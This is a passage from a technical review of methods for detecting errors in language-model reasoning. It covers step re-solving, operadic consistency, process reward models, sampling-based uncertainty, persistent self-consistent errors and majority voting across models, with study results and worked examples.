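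which is 0.74 for the judge and 0.725 for re-solving. Re-solving ranks the solutions slightly worse but finds 30 more of the errors.

Shi and colleagues also explain the gains in accuracy this way. When the judge finds fault with a solution, it is usually right, but it misses many wrong solutions. The adaptive method re-solves only the solutions that the judge approved. In the example, these include 50 wrong solutions, and re-solving flags 40 of them if the two methods miss errors independently. Together, the two methods find 90 of the 100 wrong solutions. Re-solving also flags about 34 right solutions, which would be a serious flaw in a filter that discards whatever it flags, but in a repair method mostly leads to unnecessary rewrites.

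Shi and colleagues also assume the model will keep a correct solution after a false alarm, but they didn't measure how often it does. GPT-4.1-nano often failed to keep correct Sudoku grids when rewriting, so the assumption is doubtful, at least for weak models.

### Detecting a wrong solution and locating the mistake

The test measures whether the scores separate wrong solutions from right ones. The repair depends on whether the lowest-scoring step contains the mistake, and the test doesn't measure this.

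Step scores can locate the mistake in a wrong solution but fail to rank right solutions above wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose a wrong solution has step scores of 1, 0.6 and 1, and the mistake is in its second step. A right solution to a harder problem has scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. The detector ranks this pair incorrectly because the right solution has the lower minimum score. But the lowest score in the wrong solution still identifies the step that needs repair. In other cases, a step after the mistake might have the lowest score. The detector would then correctly rank the solution as suspicious, but the program would repair the wrong step.

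ProcessBench marks the first wrong step in each flawed solution, so Shi and colleagues could have tested whether their scores locate that step, but they used the benchmark only to classify whole solutions. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) tests location on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, using a method called PRO that is designed to distinguish the step where a mistake becomes visible from the step that introduced it. With four underlying models, PRO found the first wrong step in 68 to 81% of the flawed solutions and correctly passed 91 to 95% of the flawless ones. The corresponding ranges for the premise-checking method of Mukherjee and colleagues were 58 to 78% and 75 to 89%. There seems to be no comparable figure for re-solving.

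### Redoing a step against checking it

Redoing steps did better than direct checking in a 2023 test. Miao and colleagues compared SelfCheck with four kinds of direct check on 100 MathQA questions, using GPT-3.5 as the checker. The accuracy in the table averages the share of right solutions that passed and the share of wrong solutions that failed, so guessing scores 50%.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
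| One verdict on the whole solution | 55.0% |
| A verdict on each step, given all the earlier steps | 57.2% |
| A verdict on each step, given only the relevant material | 63.1% |
| The same, with a worked example of a check | 64.2% |
| SelfCheck: redo each step and compare | 66.7% |

Miao and colleagues conclude that models are better at solving than at checking. The figures give this some support, but redoing the step accounts for only part of the gain. SelfCheck scores 3.6 points higher than the matching direct check, or 2.5 points higher if that check includes a worked example. The largest improvement, 5.9 points, is between the two ways of asking for a verdict on a step without a worked example. The better one supplied only the relevant earlier material and listed types of error to look for. Much of SelfCheck's advantage over a simple step check may therefore come from a shorter and clearer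 prompt.

The sample was also small. If each question had one solution, the standard error of each figure would be roughly 5 points. Even with 1,000 independent solutions it would be about 1.5 points, and solutions to the same question aren't independent. The lead over the best direct check could easily be chance, but the lead over the whole-solution verdict is more convincing.

On the larger test sets, Miao and colleagues accepted only solutions whose SelfCheck scores were above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, the share of accepted solutions that were right rose from 67.5% to 76.5% on GSM8K, from 59.4% to 82.2% on MathQA and from 34.6% to 50.8% on MATH. So the scores were useful, but about half the accepted MATH solutions were still wrong, and the stricter thresholds also rejected more right solutions.

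The two studies differ in their models, problems and ways of combining step results, so their findings don't contradict each other. The results most likely reversed because direct judging has improved. GPT-3.5 approved almost everything, while GPT-5-mini's verdicts were hard for any step score to beat.

### Comparing a direct answer with a composed one

Re-solving compares two answers to the same sub-question, whereas *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) compares two final answers to the whole question. A model answers the question directly, then answers its parts in order, and the score measures whether the results agree. The name comes from operads, mathematical structures that describe how to combine operations with several inputs and one output. Here the operations are question templates with blanks, and the answer to one question fills a blank in the next.

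Their example is "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" It is split into three questions: when the war ended, who was president then and who his wife was. In an invented case, a model answers the full question with Eleanor Roosevelt, the best-known First Lady of the war years. When asked the three questions separately, it answers September 1945, then Harry Truman, then Bess Truman. The two final answers disagree, so at least one is wrong. Here the direct answer is wrong, because Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945 and Truman succeeded him.

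Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the model answers the first part with just "1945", the next question is ambiguous, since Roosevelt and Truman were both president that year. The model might choose Roosevelt, and both routes would then lead to Eleanor Roosevelt.

Bottman and colleagues tested the check on two-part questions. Each check takes three model calls, one for the direct answer and one for each part, all with greedy decoding. One real example asks who the female star of *Gone with the Wind* was married to. When asked directly, the reasoning model Cogito v2.1 answered Clark Gable, her co-star. When asked in parts, it identified Vivien Leigh and named her husbands, including Laurence Olivier, the expected answer. The check can also raise a false alarm when a part is vague. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered "Greek mythology" when asked which mythology the birthplace of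 the sculptor Eutychides belongs to. But the second part asked only what his birthplace, the city of Sicyon, "is a part of", and the model answered with the region, Corinthia.

### What operadic consistency predicts

Bottman and colleagues tested twelve models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 403 to 625 questions from each of four collections. Human annotators had written the parts. Across the twelve models, the correlation between a model's accuracy and how often its two routes agreed was 0.86 to 0.94, depending on the collection. Ordinary self-consistency over ten chains of thought correlated with accuracy about as strongly on HotpotQA (0.93) and DROP (0.87), but much less strongly on MuSiQue (0.43) and StrategyQA (0.46).

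The agreement rate can therefore estimate a new model's accuracy without an answer key. When the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its accuracy from the other eleven, the average error was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for self-consistency.

But a high correlation across models doesn't show that the score can identify a model's wrong answers. A model could agree with itself on 60% of questions and be right on 60% of them, with no connection between the two on individual questions. The table addresses this more directly by giving a pseudo-$R^2$ for each signal used alone. This is the fraction by which the signal reduces prediction error (log-loss) compared with always predicting the average accuracy, so zero means the signal doesn't help.

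| Signal | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operadic consistency | 0.179 | 0.199 | 0.180 | 0.089 |
| Agreement among ten chains of thought | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| Agreement among ten short answers | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.183 | 0.152 |
| Semantic entropy of ten chains | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.191 | 0.152 |
| Model's probability that its answer is right | 0.041 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.044 |
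| Agreement among ten answers to the second part | 0.061 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| Skywork process reward model | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.039 |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. Operadic consistency was the best single signal on two collections and used three calls instead of ten. Adding it to agreement among three chains of thought raised the AUROC by between 0.092 and 0.164.

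One feature of the study's design favours operadic consistency over agreement among chains of thought. The study counted a question as correct if the model's short direct answer was right. Operadic consistency compares that answer with another one, while agreement among chains does not use it. If ten chains all reach Bess Truman and the direct answer is Eleanor Roosevelt, the chains agree perfectly, but the study counts the question as wrong. The share of chains that match the direct answer would have been a fairer comparison.

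The results for five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.6, are less open to this objection, because these models also reason before they give their direct answers. A second model extracted the parts from the reasoning model's own chain of thought, and the researchers dropped chains that didn't divide into two parts. Over 1,878 combinations of model and question, self-consistency with three samples was now the stronger single signal, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.174 against 0.128. The two together reached 0.226. Their correlation was only 0.39, which explains why combining them helped. Combining them raised AUROC by 0.050 to 0.134 over three samples alone, but the gain shrank with ten samples and could then have been zero on two of the four collections.

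### Why repeating the second part didn't help

Bottman and colleagues also tested whether operadic consistency might just measure how unstable the model is when it answers in parts. They kept the first answer fixed, asked the second part ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and measured how often the ten answers agreed. They then added this agreement rate to a regression that already included operadic consistency, agreement among chains of thought and semantic entropy. The coefficient on the agreement rate was negative on all four collections, significantly so on HotpotQA and StrategyQA.

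This result is awkward for re-solving, which also asks a sub-question repeatedly with the earlier answers fixed. If agreement among those answers adds nothing to signals that take less compute, a step score might not be worth computing. The negative coefficient means that among questions with the same values of the other three signals, more agreement went with lower accuracy. It doesn't show that agreement is a bad sign by itself. One possible reason for the coefficient is that when the answer reached through sub-questions is stable, it is stronger evidence against a direct answer that contradicts it.

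Another difference from re-solving, which probably matters a great deal, is that Bottman and colleagues compared the ten answers with each other, while a step score compares them with the original sub-answer. Suppose a chain of thought correctly identifies Truman as president but names Eleanor Roosevelt as his wife. If all ten new answers are Bess Truman, their agreement with each other is 1, and only the comparison with the original sub-answer gives the wrong step a low score, in this case 0.

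The study also differs in smaller ways. It repeated only the second part, so it couldn't detect an unstable first answer. The models answered in a few words without reasoning, and the study used agreement between answers to predict whether the direct answer was right, not the answer in parts. Bottman and colleagues expect that sampling the first part as well would only weaken the signal, but they didn't test this. It could instead strengthen the signal by exposing first answers that vary.

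The experiment with reasoning models comes closer to re-solving, since it amounts to almost a single re-solve of the last step. The program inserts the first answer from the model's own chain into the second sub-question, asks the model that question once more, and compares the result with the original final answer. The comparison did add information to ordinary sampling. Together, the two results suggest that most of the information comes from checking a new answer against the old one, and less from generating the new answer many times.

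### Process reward models as a rival

The same study allows a limited comparison with process reward models, which are trained to grade reasoning steps. Skywork's model graded the sub-questions and their answers, and the lowest grade served as the signal. This signal was weak on its own, as the table shows, but it added information to the other signals on StrategyQA and DROP. RLHFlow's model was almost useless.

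Both were tested outside the subjects they were mainly trained on. Skywork trained its model mainly on mathematics and code, and the questions in this study were mostly factual. Bottman and colleagues name two newer models, VersaPRM and DPRM, as fairer comparisons but didn't test them. So the study shows that a mathematical grader transfers poorly to factual questions, but not whether re-solving can perform as well as a current process reward model in mathematics.

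Many process reward models also depend on repeated sampling, but during training. Developers take the beginning of a solution, sample $N$ continuations from it and count the $K$ that reach the known correct answer. The model learns to predict the success rate, $K/N$. Re-solving also counts sampled attempts, but it has no answer key, so it can count only those that match the old answer.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) argues against treating the ratio $K/N$ as exact. Three successes out of four and 30 out of 40 both give 0.75, but the standard error is about 0.22 with four samples and 0.07 with 40. Its model, BetaPRM, therefore learns from the counts and predicts a distribution, whose mean is the estimated success rate and whose concentration indicates how reliable the estimate is. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026)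 also predicts a distribution, because success rates learned from examples can be inaccurate. A step score of 0.8 from five re-solves is also uncertain, but Socratic Self-Refine attaches no measure of reliability to it.

### How much more samples help

Each re-solve requires a model call, so it matters how quickly the signal improves with more samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured this for whole answers, using three open reasoning models and 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. Each sample was a complete chain of thought with an answer and a stated confidence in it. The study compared three scores: the share of samples that gave the most common answer, the average confidence of those samples, and the mean of the two. The table gives the AUROC for each score.

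| Field and signal | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: agreement | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Mathematics: stated confidence | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Mathematics: both | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science and technology: agreement | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Science and technology: stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Science and technology: both | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
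| Humanities: agreement | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities: stated confidence | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| Humanities: both | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence across two samples did better in every field than using either signal alone with eight samples. Part of the reason is that two samples either match or they don't, so most pairs of questions tie on agreement. If the samples match on 90% of the questions the model gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong, the AUROC for agreement is only 0.70. Stated confidence can break these ties and also adds information of its own. Del and colleagues found that the two signals were least correlated in mathematics and when there were few samples, and that combining them helped most in those same cases.

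More samples don't always make agreement much more informative. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, the AUROC of agreement rose only from 0.570 with two samples to 0.597 with eight, as one would expect if the model often repeats its mistakes. Long reasoning may make agreement less informative. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length, agreement among its answers separated right from wrong less well than when it reasoned briefly, even with the same total number of tokens. Del and colleagues had suspected that a long chain might already try out and reject alternatives that would otherwise show up as differences between samples.

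These figures suggest that re-solving with eight attempts instead of five would bring a modest gain, and that asking for a confidence rating with each new answer might bring a larger one. But sub-questions are shorter and easier than whole problems, so their curve could look different. The combined score's strength also fits Shi and colleagues' finding that a judge and re-solving work best together.

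*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from the same samples by having the model compare them. The model produces five solutions and then judges which is better in each of four randomly chosen pairs that link all five. A program turns these judgments into a ranking, and the process is repeated with other pairs. If the ranking keeps changing, the solutions count as less reliable. On the MATH-500 problems, adding this instability to the spread of answers raised the AUROC by 0.024 to 0.036 for five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. On HotpotQA, which mostly tests factual recall, the combination did worse for Claude than the spread of answers alone.

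These AUROC values need careful interpretation because the study labeled a question unreliable if any of its five answers was wrong. When answers differ in substance, at least one must be wrong, so disagreement almost guarantees the label. It is still difficult to tell unanimous right answers from unanimous wrong ones. The ranking can help with this because it can vary even when all five answers are identical.

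### Reading probabilities instead of sampling

*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a question from uncertainty about an answer given one particular chain of thought. Agreement among whole answers measures uncertainty about the question, so it gives two chains with the same answer the same score, even if only one is sound. To assess a particular chain, one can instead use the probabilities the model computes while reading or writing it. This takes much less computation, but requires access to those probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

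Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, apply this to questions with a fixed list of answers. Their program cuts the chain off after each step, adds a short request for the answer and reads the probability of each option. The model doesn't have to write any new text. If $p_i$ is the probability of the chain's eventual answer after step $i$ of $T$, the best of their scores is a weighted average,

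$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}v_i\,p_i,\qquad v_i=\frac{e^{\beta i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}e^{\beta j/T}},$$

where a positive $\beta$ gives later steps more weight. Suppose the probability of the eventual answer is 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 after four steps. The plain average is 0.525, and with $\beta = 2$ the weighted average is about 0.64.

With Qwen2.5-7B, this score had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84 on four multiple-choice datasets, compared with 0.53 to 0.59 for the probability of the final output alone. Most of the improvement came from including the earlier steps. Using exact probabilities, instead of recording only whether the eventual answer was the most probable, added 0.03 to 0.13, and giving later steps more weight added less than 0.01. Yu and colleagues compared their score only with methods that need a single solution, so it isn't known how it compares with agreement among sampled solutions.

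The probability of an answer can be low after a correct early step because the model may not have worked out the answer yet. It can also be high after a wrong step, since a mistake raises the probability of the wrong answer it leads to. The method therefore scores how the whole chain develops and can't replace a step score for choosing what to repair.

A program can also score each step by the probabilities of its own tokens. Averaging over the whole step can make a doubtful result hard to detect when the other words are predictable. For example, if 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one digit has a probability of 0.5, the average is still 0.97. *GUT* (2026) first averages over short runs of neighbouring tokens and then combines the values at selected positions. A run of four that includes the doubtful digit would average 0.87. But these probabilities depend on wording as well as content.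 If a model's probability is split between "thus" and "so", the word it produces will have a low probability even though both lead to the same equation.

### Continuing the chain from every point

A model can continue the original chain from some point to a final answer instead of answering a sub-question. Repeating this many times shows how likely each answer is at that point. A sudden change in these probabilities from one point to the next marks where the chain shifted to a different answer.

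In a version of the circle problem with invented figures, 80 of 100 continuations end in $9\pi$ before the model completes the square. After the faulty equation, only 15 do, and most of the others end in $9\pi/4$. This drop identifies the step that decided the answer without splitting the chain into questions. But a correct step in a chain that was heading for a wrong answer could cause an equally sharp change, so the method doesn't show which answer is right.

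Re-solving each step also takes a lot of sampling. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) used about 1.77 billion tokens to analyse two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. They sampled 200 continuations for every likely next token, at every token position for one model and at every sentence for the other. The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of continuations. Most of the small ups and downs along a chain were therefore sampling noise, and the real probabilities stayed nearly constant between a few sharp changes.

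Bigelow and colleagues used this pattern to reduce the computation needed. Their program looks for sharp changes and pools samples from neighbouring positions that lie between those changes. When they sampled at every fourth token, five continuations per position with pooling were as accurate as about 25 without it, and 30 were as accurate as about 100. With 100 continuations, pooling no longer helped. Combining pooling with sampling at fewer positions cut the total computation to an eighth with little extra error. Near the largest changes, however, pooling was slightly less accurate than using the raw data, and sampling at widely spaced positions could miss a change altogether.

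Re-solving can't use this shortcut directly. The shortcut works because every continuation ends in an answer to the same question, so samples from neighbouring positions estimate nearly the same probabilities. Re-solves of neighbouring steps answer different sub-questions, so five sampled answers for a radius can't make up for having too few for an area.

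## Controlled experiments on errors that recur in every sample

Re-solving can flag a mistake only if some of the new answers differ from it. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied mistakes that stay the same in every sample. They recorded a model's greedy answer to each question and drew fifteen more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all fifteen samples meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

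This definition picks out errors that are almost certain to recur. A wrong answer that the model gives 99% of the time would appear in all fifteen samples in 86% of cases, but one it gives 90% of the time would do so in only 21%. A higher temperature would turn some self-consistent errors into inconsistent ones.

### Larger models and the errors that remain

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science questions (SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

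Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of all errors. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors on 1,000 questions, and a larger one makes 80 and 100. Accuracy rises from 60% to 82%, but the self-consistent share of errors rises from 25% to 56%. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may cause these errors, but they didn't test either explanation.

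They then tested several detectors on two sets of answers with the same number of errors. One set contained only inconsistent errors and the other only self-consistent errors. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Average token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
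| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activations | 0.908 | 0.729 |
| The same, plus activations of a second model | 0.939 | 0.829 |

Semantic entropy, the only detector here that relies on repeated sampling, fell from an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.46. Much of this fall follows from the definition of these errors. They recur in every sample, so a right answer can tie with them on agreement but can't beat them. If 92% of the right answers are also unanimous, the AUROC is 0.92/2, or 0.46. The other detectors don't count matching samples, so their lower scores are more informative. They suggest that these errors also look more like correct answers inside the model.

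### Switching reasoning on and off

Newer models usually reason at length before they answer, which could make their errors more or less varied. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't show which, because the two usually differ in training and size as well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by testing Qwen3, which lets users switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. The 8B and 32B versions each answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. Four other models, included for comparison, brought the total to 74,944 samples.

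Althoubi used a collision index to measure how often wrong answers coincide. Let $n$ be the number of wrong samples for problem $p$, and let $n_a$ be how many of them end in answer $a$. The index is then

$$C(p)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_a n_a(n_a-1).$$

This is the probability that two wrong samples, drawn at random without replacement, give the same answer. Suppose a model solves the earlier circle problem eight times. Two samples give the correct area, $9\pi$, three give $9\pi/4$, two give $3\pi$ and one gives $36\pi$. The index ignores the correct samples, so $n = 6$ and

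$$C=\frac{3\cdot 2+2\cdot 1+1\cdot 0}{6\cdot 5}=\frac{8}{30}\approx 0.27.$$

If five of the six wrong samples gave $9\pi/4$, the index would be 20/30, or 0.67. The index is defined only for problems with at least two wrong samples.

The table gives each benchmark's average index and the share of its problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, which Althoubi calls the danger zone.

| Benchmark and model size | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Danger zone, reasoning off | Danger zone, reasoning on |
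|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME, 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME, 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
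| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers coincided more often when reasoning was on. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they involve only two sets of weights. Four of the ten differences also had confidence intervals that included zero, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single figure.

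Turning reasoning on also changes which problems qualify for the comparison, because a problem needs at least two wrong samples. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 117 such problems with reasoning off but only 25 with it on, and those 25 were probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on the problems that qualified in both modes. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, with a median difference of 0.124.

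The 8B model also gave fewer distinct answers on MATH-500, 339 instead of 522. Althoubi presents this as a second sign of lost diversity, but a model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer distinct answers anyway, so the collision index is the better evidence.

### Why voting loses so little

On MATH-500, a majority vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors compared with a single sample, both in the four reasoning models and in the four others. More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, and voting did raise accuracy less in the reasoning models, by an average of 1.1 points compared with 3.5 in the others. But the reasoning models had less room to improve. For example, voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on and from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off, removing 31% and 32% of its errors, respectively.

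Voting easily corrects occasional slips on problems that a model usually gets right. On problems it usually gets wrong, voting can succeed only if the wrong answers split. Reasoning makes a split less likely because it concentrates the errors, but it also reduces the number of these problems. Averaged over the ten comparisons, their share fell from 36.9% to 13.6% of all problems, which roughly offsets voting's worse performance on them.

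The evidence for the harmful effect is weaker than the evidence for the helpful one. When only a minority of samples were right, voting still found the right answer on 9.8% of problems for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, voting removed a larger share of errors for the reasoning models (16.3%) than for the others (9.1%). The danger zone also shrank much less on multiple-choice questions than in mathematics. With reasoning on, a third of the GPQA-Diamond problems were still in the danger zone for the 8B model, and two wrong answers matched 77% of the time.

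In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how voting affects individual GPQA-Diamond problems. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a few problems. On the others, a wrong answer was usually more probable than the right one, so it won a large vote. Even when agreement among the samples was highest, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

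Bahuguna couldn't explain why agreement was such a poor guide. Althoubi proposes that reasoning concentrates the errors, but Bahuguna's two models weren't reasoning models, so this can't be the main explanation for those models.

Re-solving depends more on whether agreement still separates right answers from wrong ones. In Qwen3, agreement did this slightly less well with reasoning on. On MATH-500, the AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the 8B model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the 32B model. On the other benchmarks, it fell by about 0.06 for both models. Agreement remained useful, but the errors left after reasoning were harder to detect by sampling again.

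### Adding confidence to the vote

One possible remedy is to give confident samples more weight. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods. Six each used a single signal, such as token entropy or reasoning length, and the seventh combined all six. Testing them on eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with plain majority voting. None showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five did, fewer than the fourteen expected by chance.

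Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. In the remaining 1,010 cases, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. This doesn't contradict the gains that Miao and colleagues got from SelfCheck. They used two solutions per question, so every disagreement was a tie that the weights could break. With eight samples, ties are less common and a small difference in weight seldom changes the result.

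A confidence signal can also count for an answer in one setting and against it in another. In the combined method for the 8B model, a high probability for the final answer counted in the answer's favour with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. For the 32B model, it counted against the answer in both modes, though much less with reasoning off.

Bahuguna's measurements suggest why this probability is hard to use. Qwen2.5-7B gave nearly all the probability to the answer it was about to write, even in samples whose answer differed from the majority's. In the median case, the chosen letter was at least 700 million times as probable as the next-best option. The probability seems to measure how firmly the preceding reasoning points to an answer, which is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is right.

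### Asking in a different way

Every re-solve of a step uses the same prompt, so changing the wording might expose errors that repetition can't. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested how much answers to multiple-choice questions depend on the prompt. They varied features such as the order of the options, and took as the model's answer the option with the highest probability, adjusted for length. This removed the randomness of sampling, so any variation in the answers came from the prompt.

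The effect depended heavily on the subject. Changing the prompt changed three older open models' answers on 18 to 23% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and on 50 to 56% of those in Med-HALT, a medical collection. The models had similarly low accuracy on both collections, but most of their errors on TruthfulQA persisted when the prompt changed, while most of those on Med-HALT were unstable.

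One Med-HALT question describes a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and may have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its answer when the order of the options changed. Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. Changing the prompt would expose the first model's error but make the second model's wrong answer look reliable.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, the study in which 53 people wrote their own prompts, counts a model as confidently wrong on a question if at least 80% of its 50 samples agree and at most 30% are right. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one person on 50% of the GPQA questions, and for everyone who tried the question on 28%. So more than half of these errors persisted with every person's prompt. But on average only about 2.5 people tried each question under the same conditions, so more varied prompts might have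 exposed more of the errors.

In a separate test on 48 questions, shuffling the options left the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer unchanged on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. Some of the original agreement therefore came from a preference for certain positions. Shuffling also lowered accuracy, from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1-mini, although these falls are uncertain with so few questions. Changing the prompt can evidently disturb right answers as well as wrong ones, which would cause false alarms in re-solving. Sub-questions usually have no options to shuffle, so only the effect of rewording applies to them.

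Asking again corrects few persistent errors. *Not One Belief* (2026) examines 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B still answered wrongly when asked a second time. Asking three more times in the same conversation corrected two of them, and asking in a new conversation corrected none. When the model was allowed to decline, it did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had consistently answered correctly. Giving the model a retrieved sentence corrected errors only to the extent that the sentence contained the answer.

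### Using a different model

If an error comes from one model's training, another model might not share it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer for only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. They used this to improve their classifier, which reads a second model's internal activations as that model processes the first one's answer. For errors by Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.879 with Llama 3.1 70B as the second model and to 0.869 with Qwen2.5-72B. Even a 3-billion-parameter model helped a little. The second model only read the answer and didn't produce its own, so this wasn't a test of re-solving.

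The 9.6% is also lower than the rate at which a second model would repeat the error. If Llama gave Qwen's wrong answer in fourteen of fifteen samples, the question wouldn't count as shared, even though a single new answer from Llama would almost always repeat Qwen's mistake.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on 15 questions and had the same most common answer on 10 of them. The models' general preferences for certain options would produce about 5 matches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 similarly matched GPT-4.1 on 10 of the 14 questions both got wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 6 of 12, which could be chance. GPT-4.1 got about half of such questions wrong, or roughly 24 of the 46, so Haiku and Sonnet would have confirmed about 40% of its wrong answers, and Opus about 25%.

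The highest figure comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. This may overstate the overlap, because a question that only one model missed would count as complete agreement if the average includes it. A few of the hardest questions were also faulty or referred to a document that the models didn't have.

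A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help. However, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would still help someone who didn't know which model was best.

The 87% covers only models that were wrong, while the 9.6% also includes questions that the other model answered correctly or inconsistently. If a second model is right on 70% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and repeats the first model's answer on 87% of the rest, it would confirm only 26% of the first model's errors.

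### A jury of models and the errors it shares

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested a panel of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved every problem once without seeing the others' answers, as a re-solver would. Liu uses the term "shared-error floor" for the share of problems on which all four gave the same wrong answer, because no measure of agreement can detect these errors.

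In the simplest version of Liu's model, a wrong answer is the popular wrong answer with probability $s$. If $p$ is the chance that a model solves a given problem and there are $M$ models, the floor is

$$s^M\,E[(1-p)^M],$$

where the second factor is the probability that all the models are wrong. Suppose four models are all wrong on 20% of problems. If $s = 0.5$, the floor is only 1.25%, but if $s = 0.9$, it is 13%. Adding models therefore helps much less when one wrong answer is especially attractive.

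The measured floor was zero on both AIME sets, 0.4% on MATH-500, 1.4% on GSM8K, 3.0% on GPQA, 4.0% on OlympiadBench and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. Liu describes the floor as near zero in mathematics and higher in science, but the OlympiadBench problems, which are mathematical, had a higher floor than GPQA's science questions.

A low floor can also be misleading when the models rarely agree. On GPQA, the panel made six unanimous errors and its unanimous answers were right 76.9% of the time, which implies that it was unanimous on only 26 of the 198 questions. On MATH-500, it was unanimous on 85% of the problems and right on 99.5% of those.

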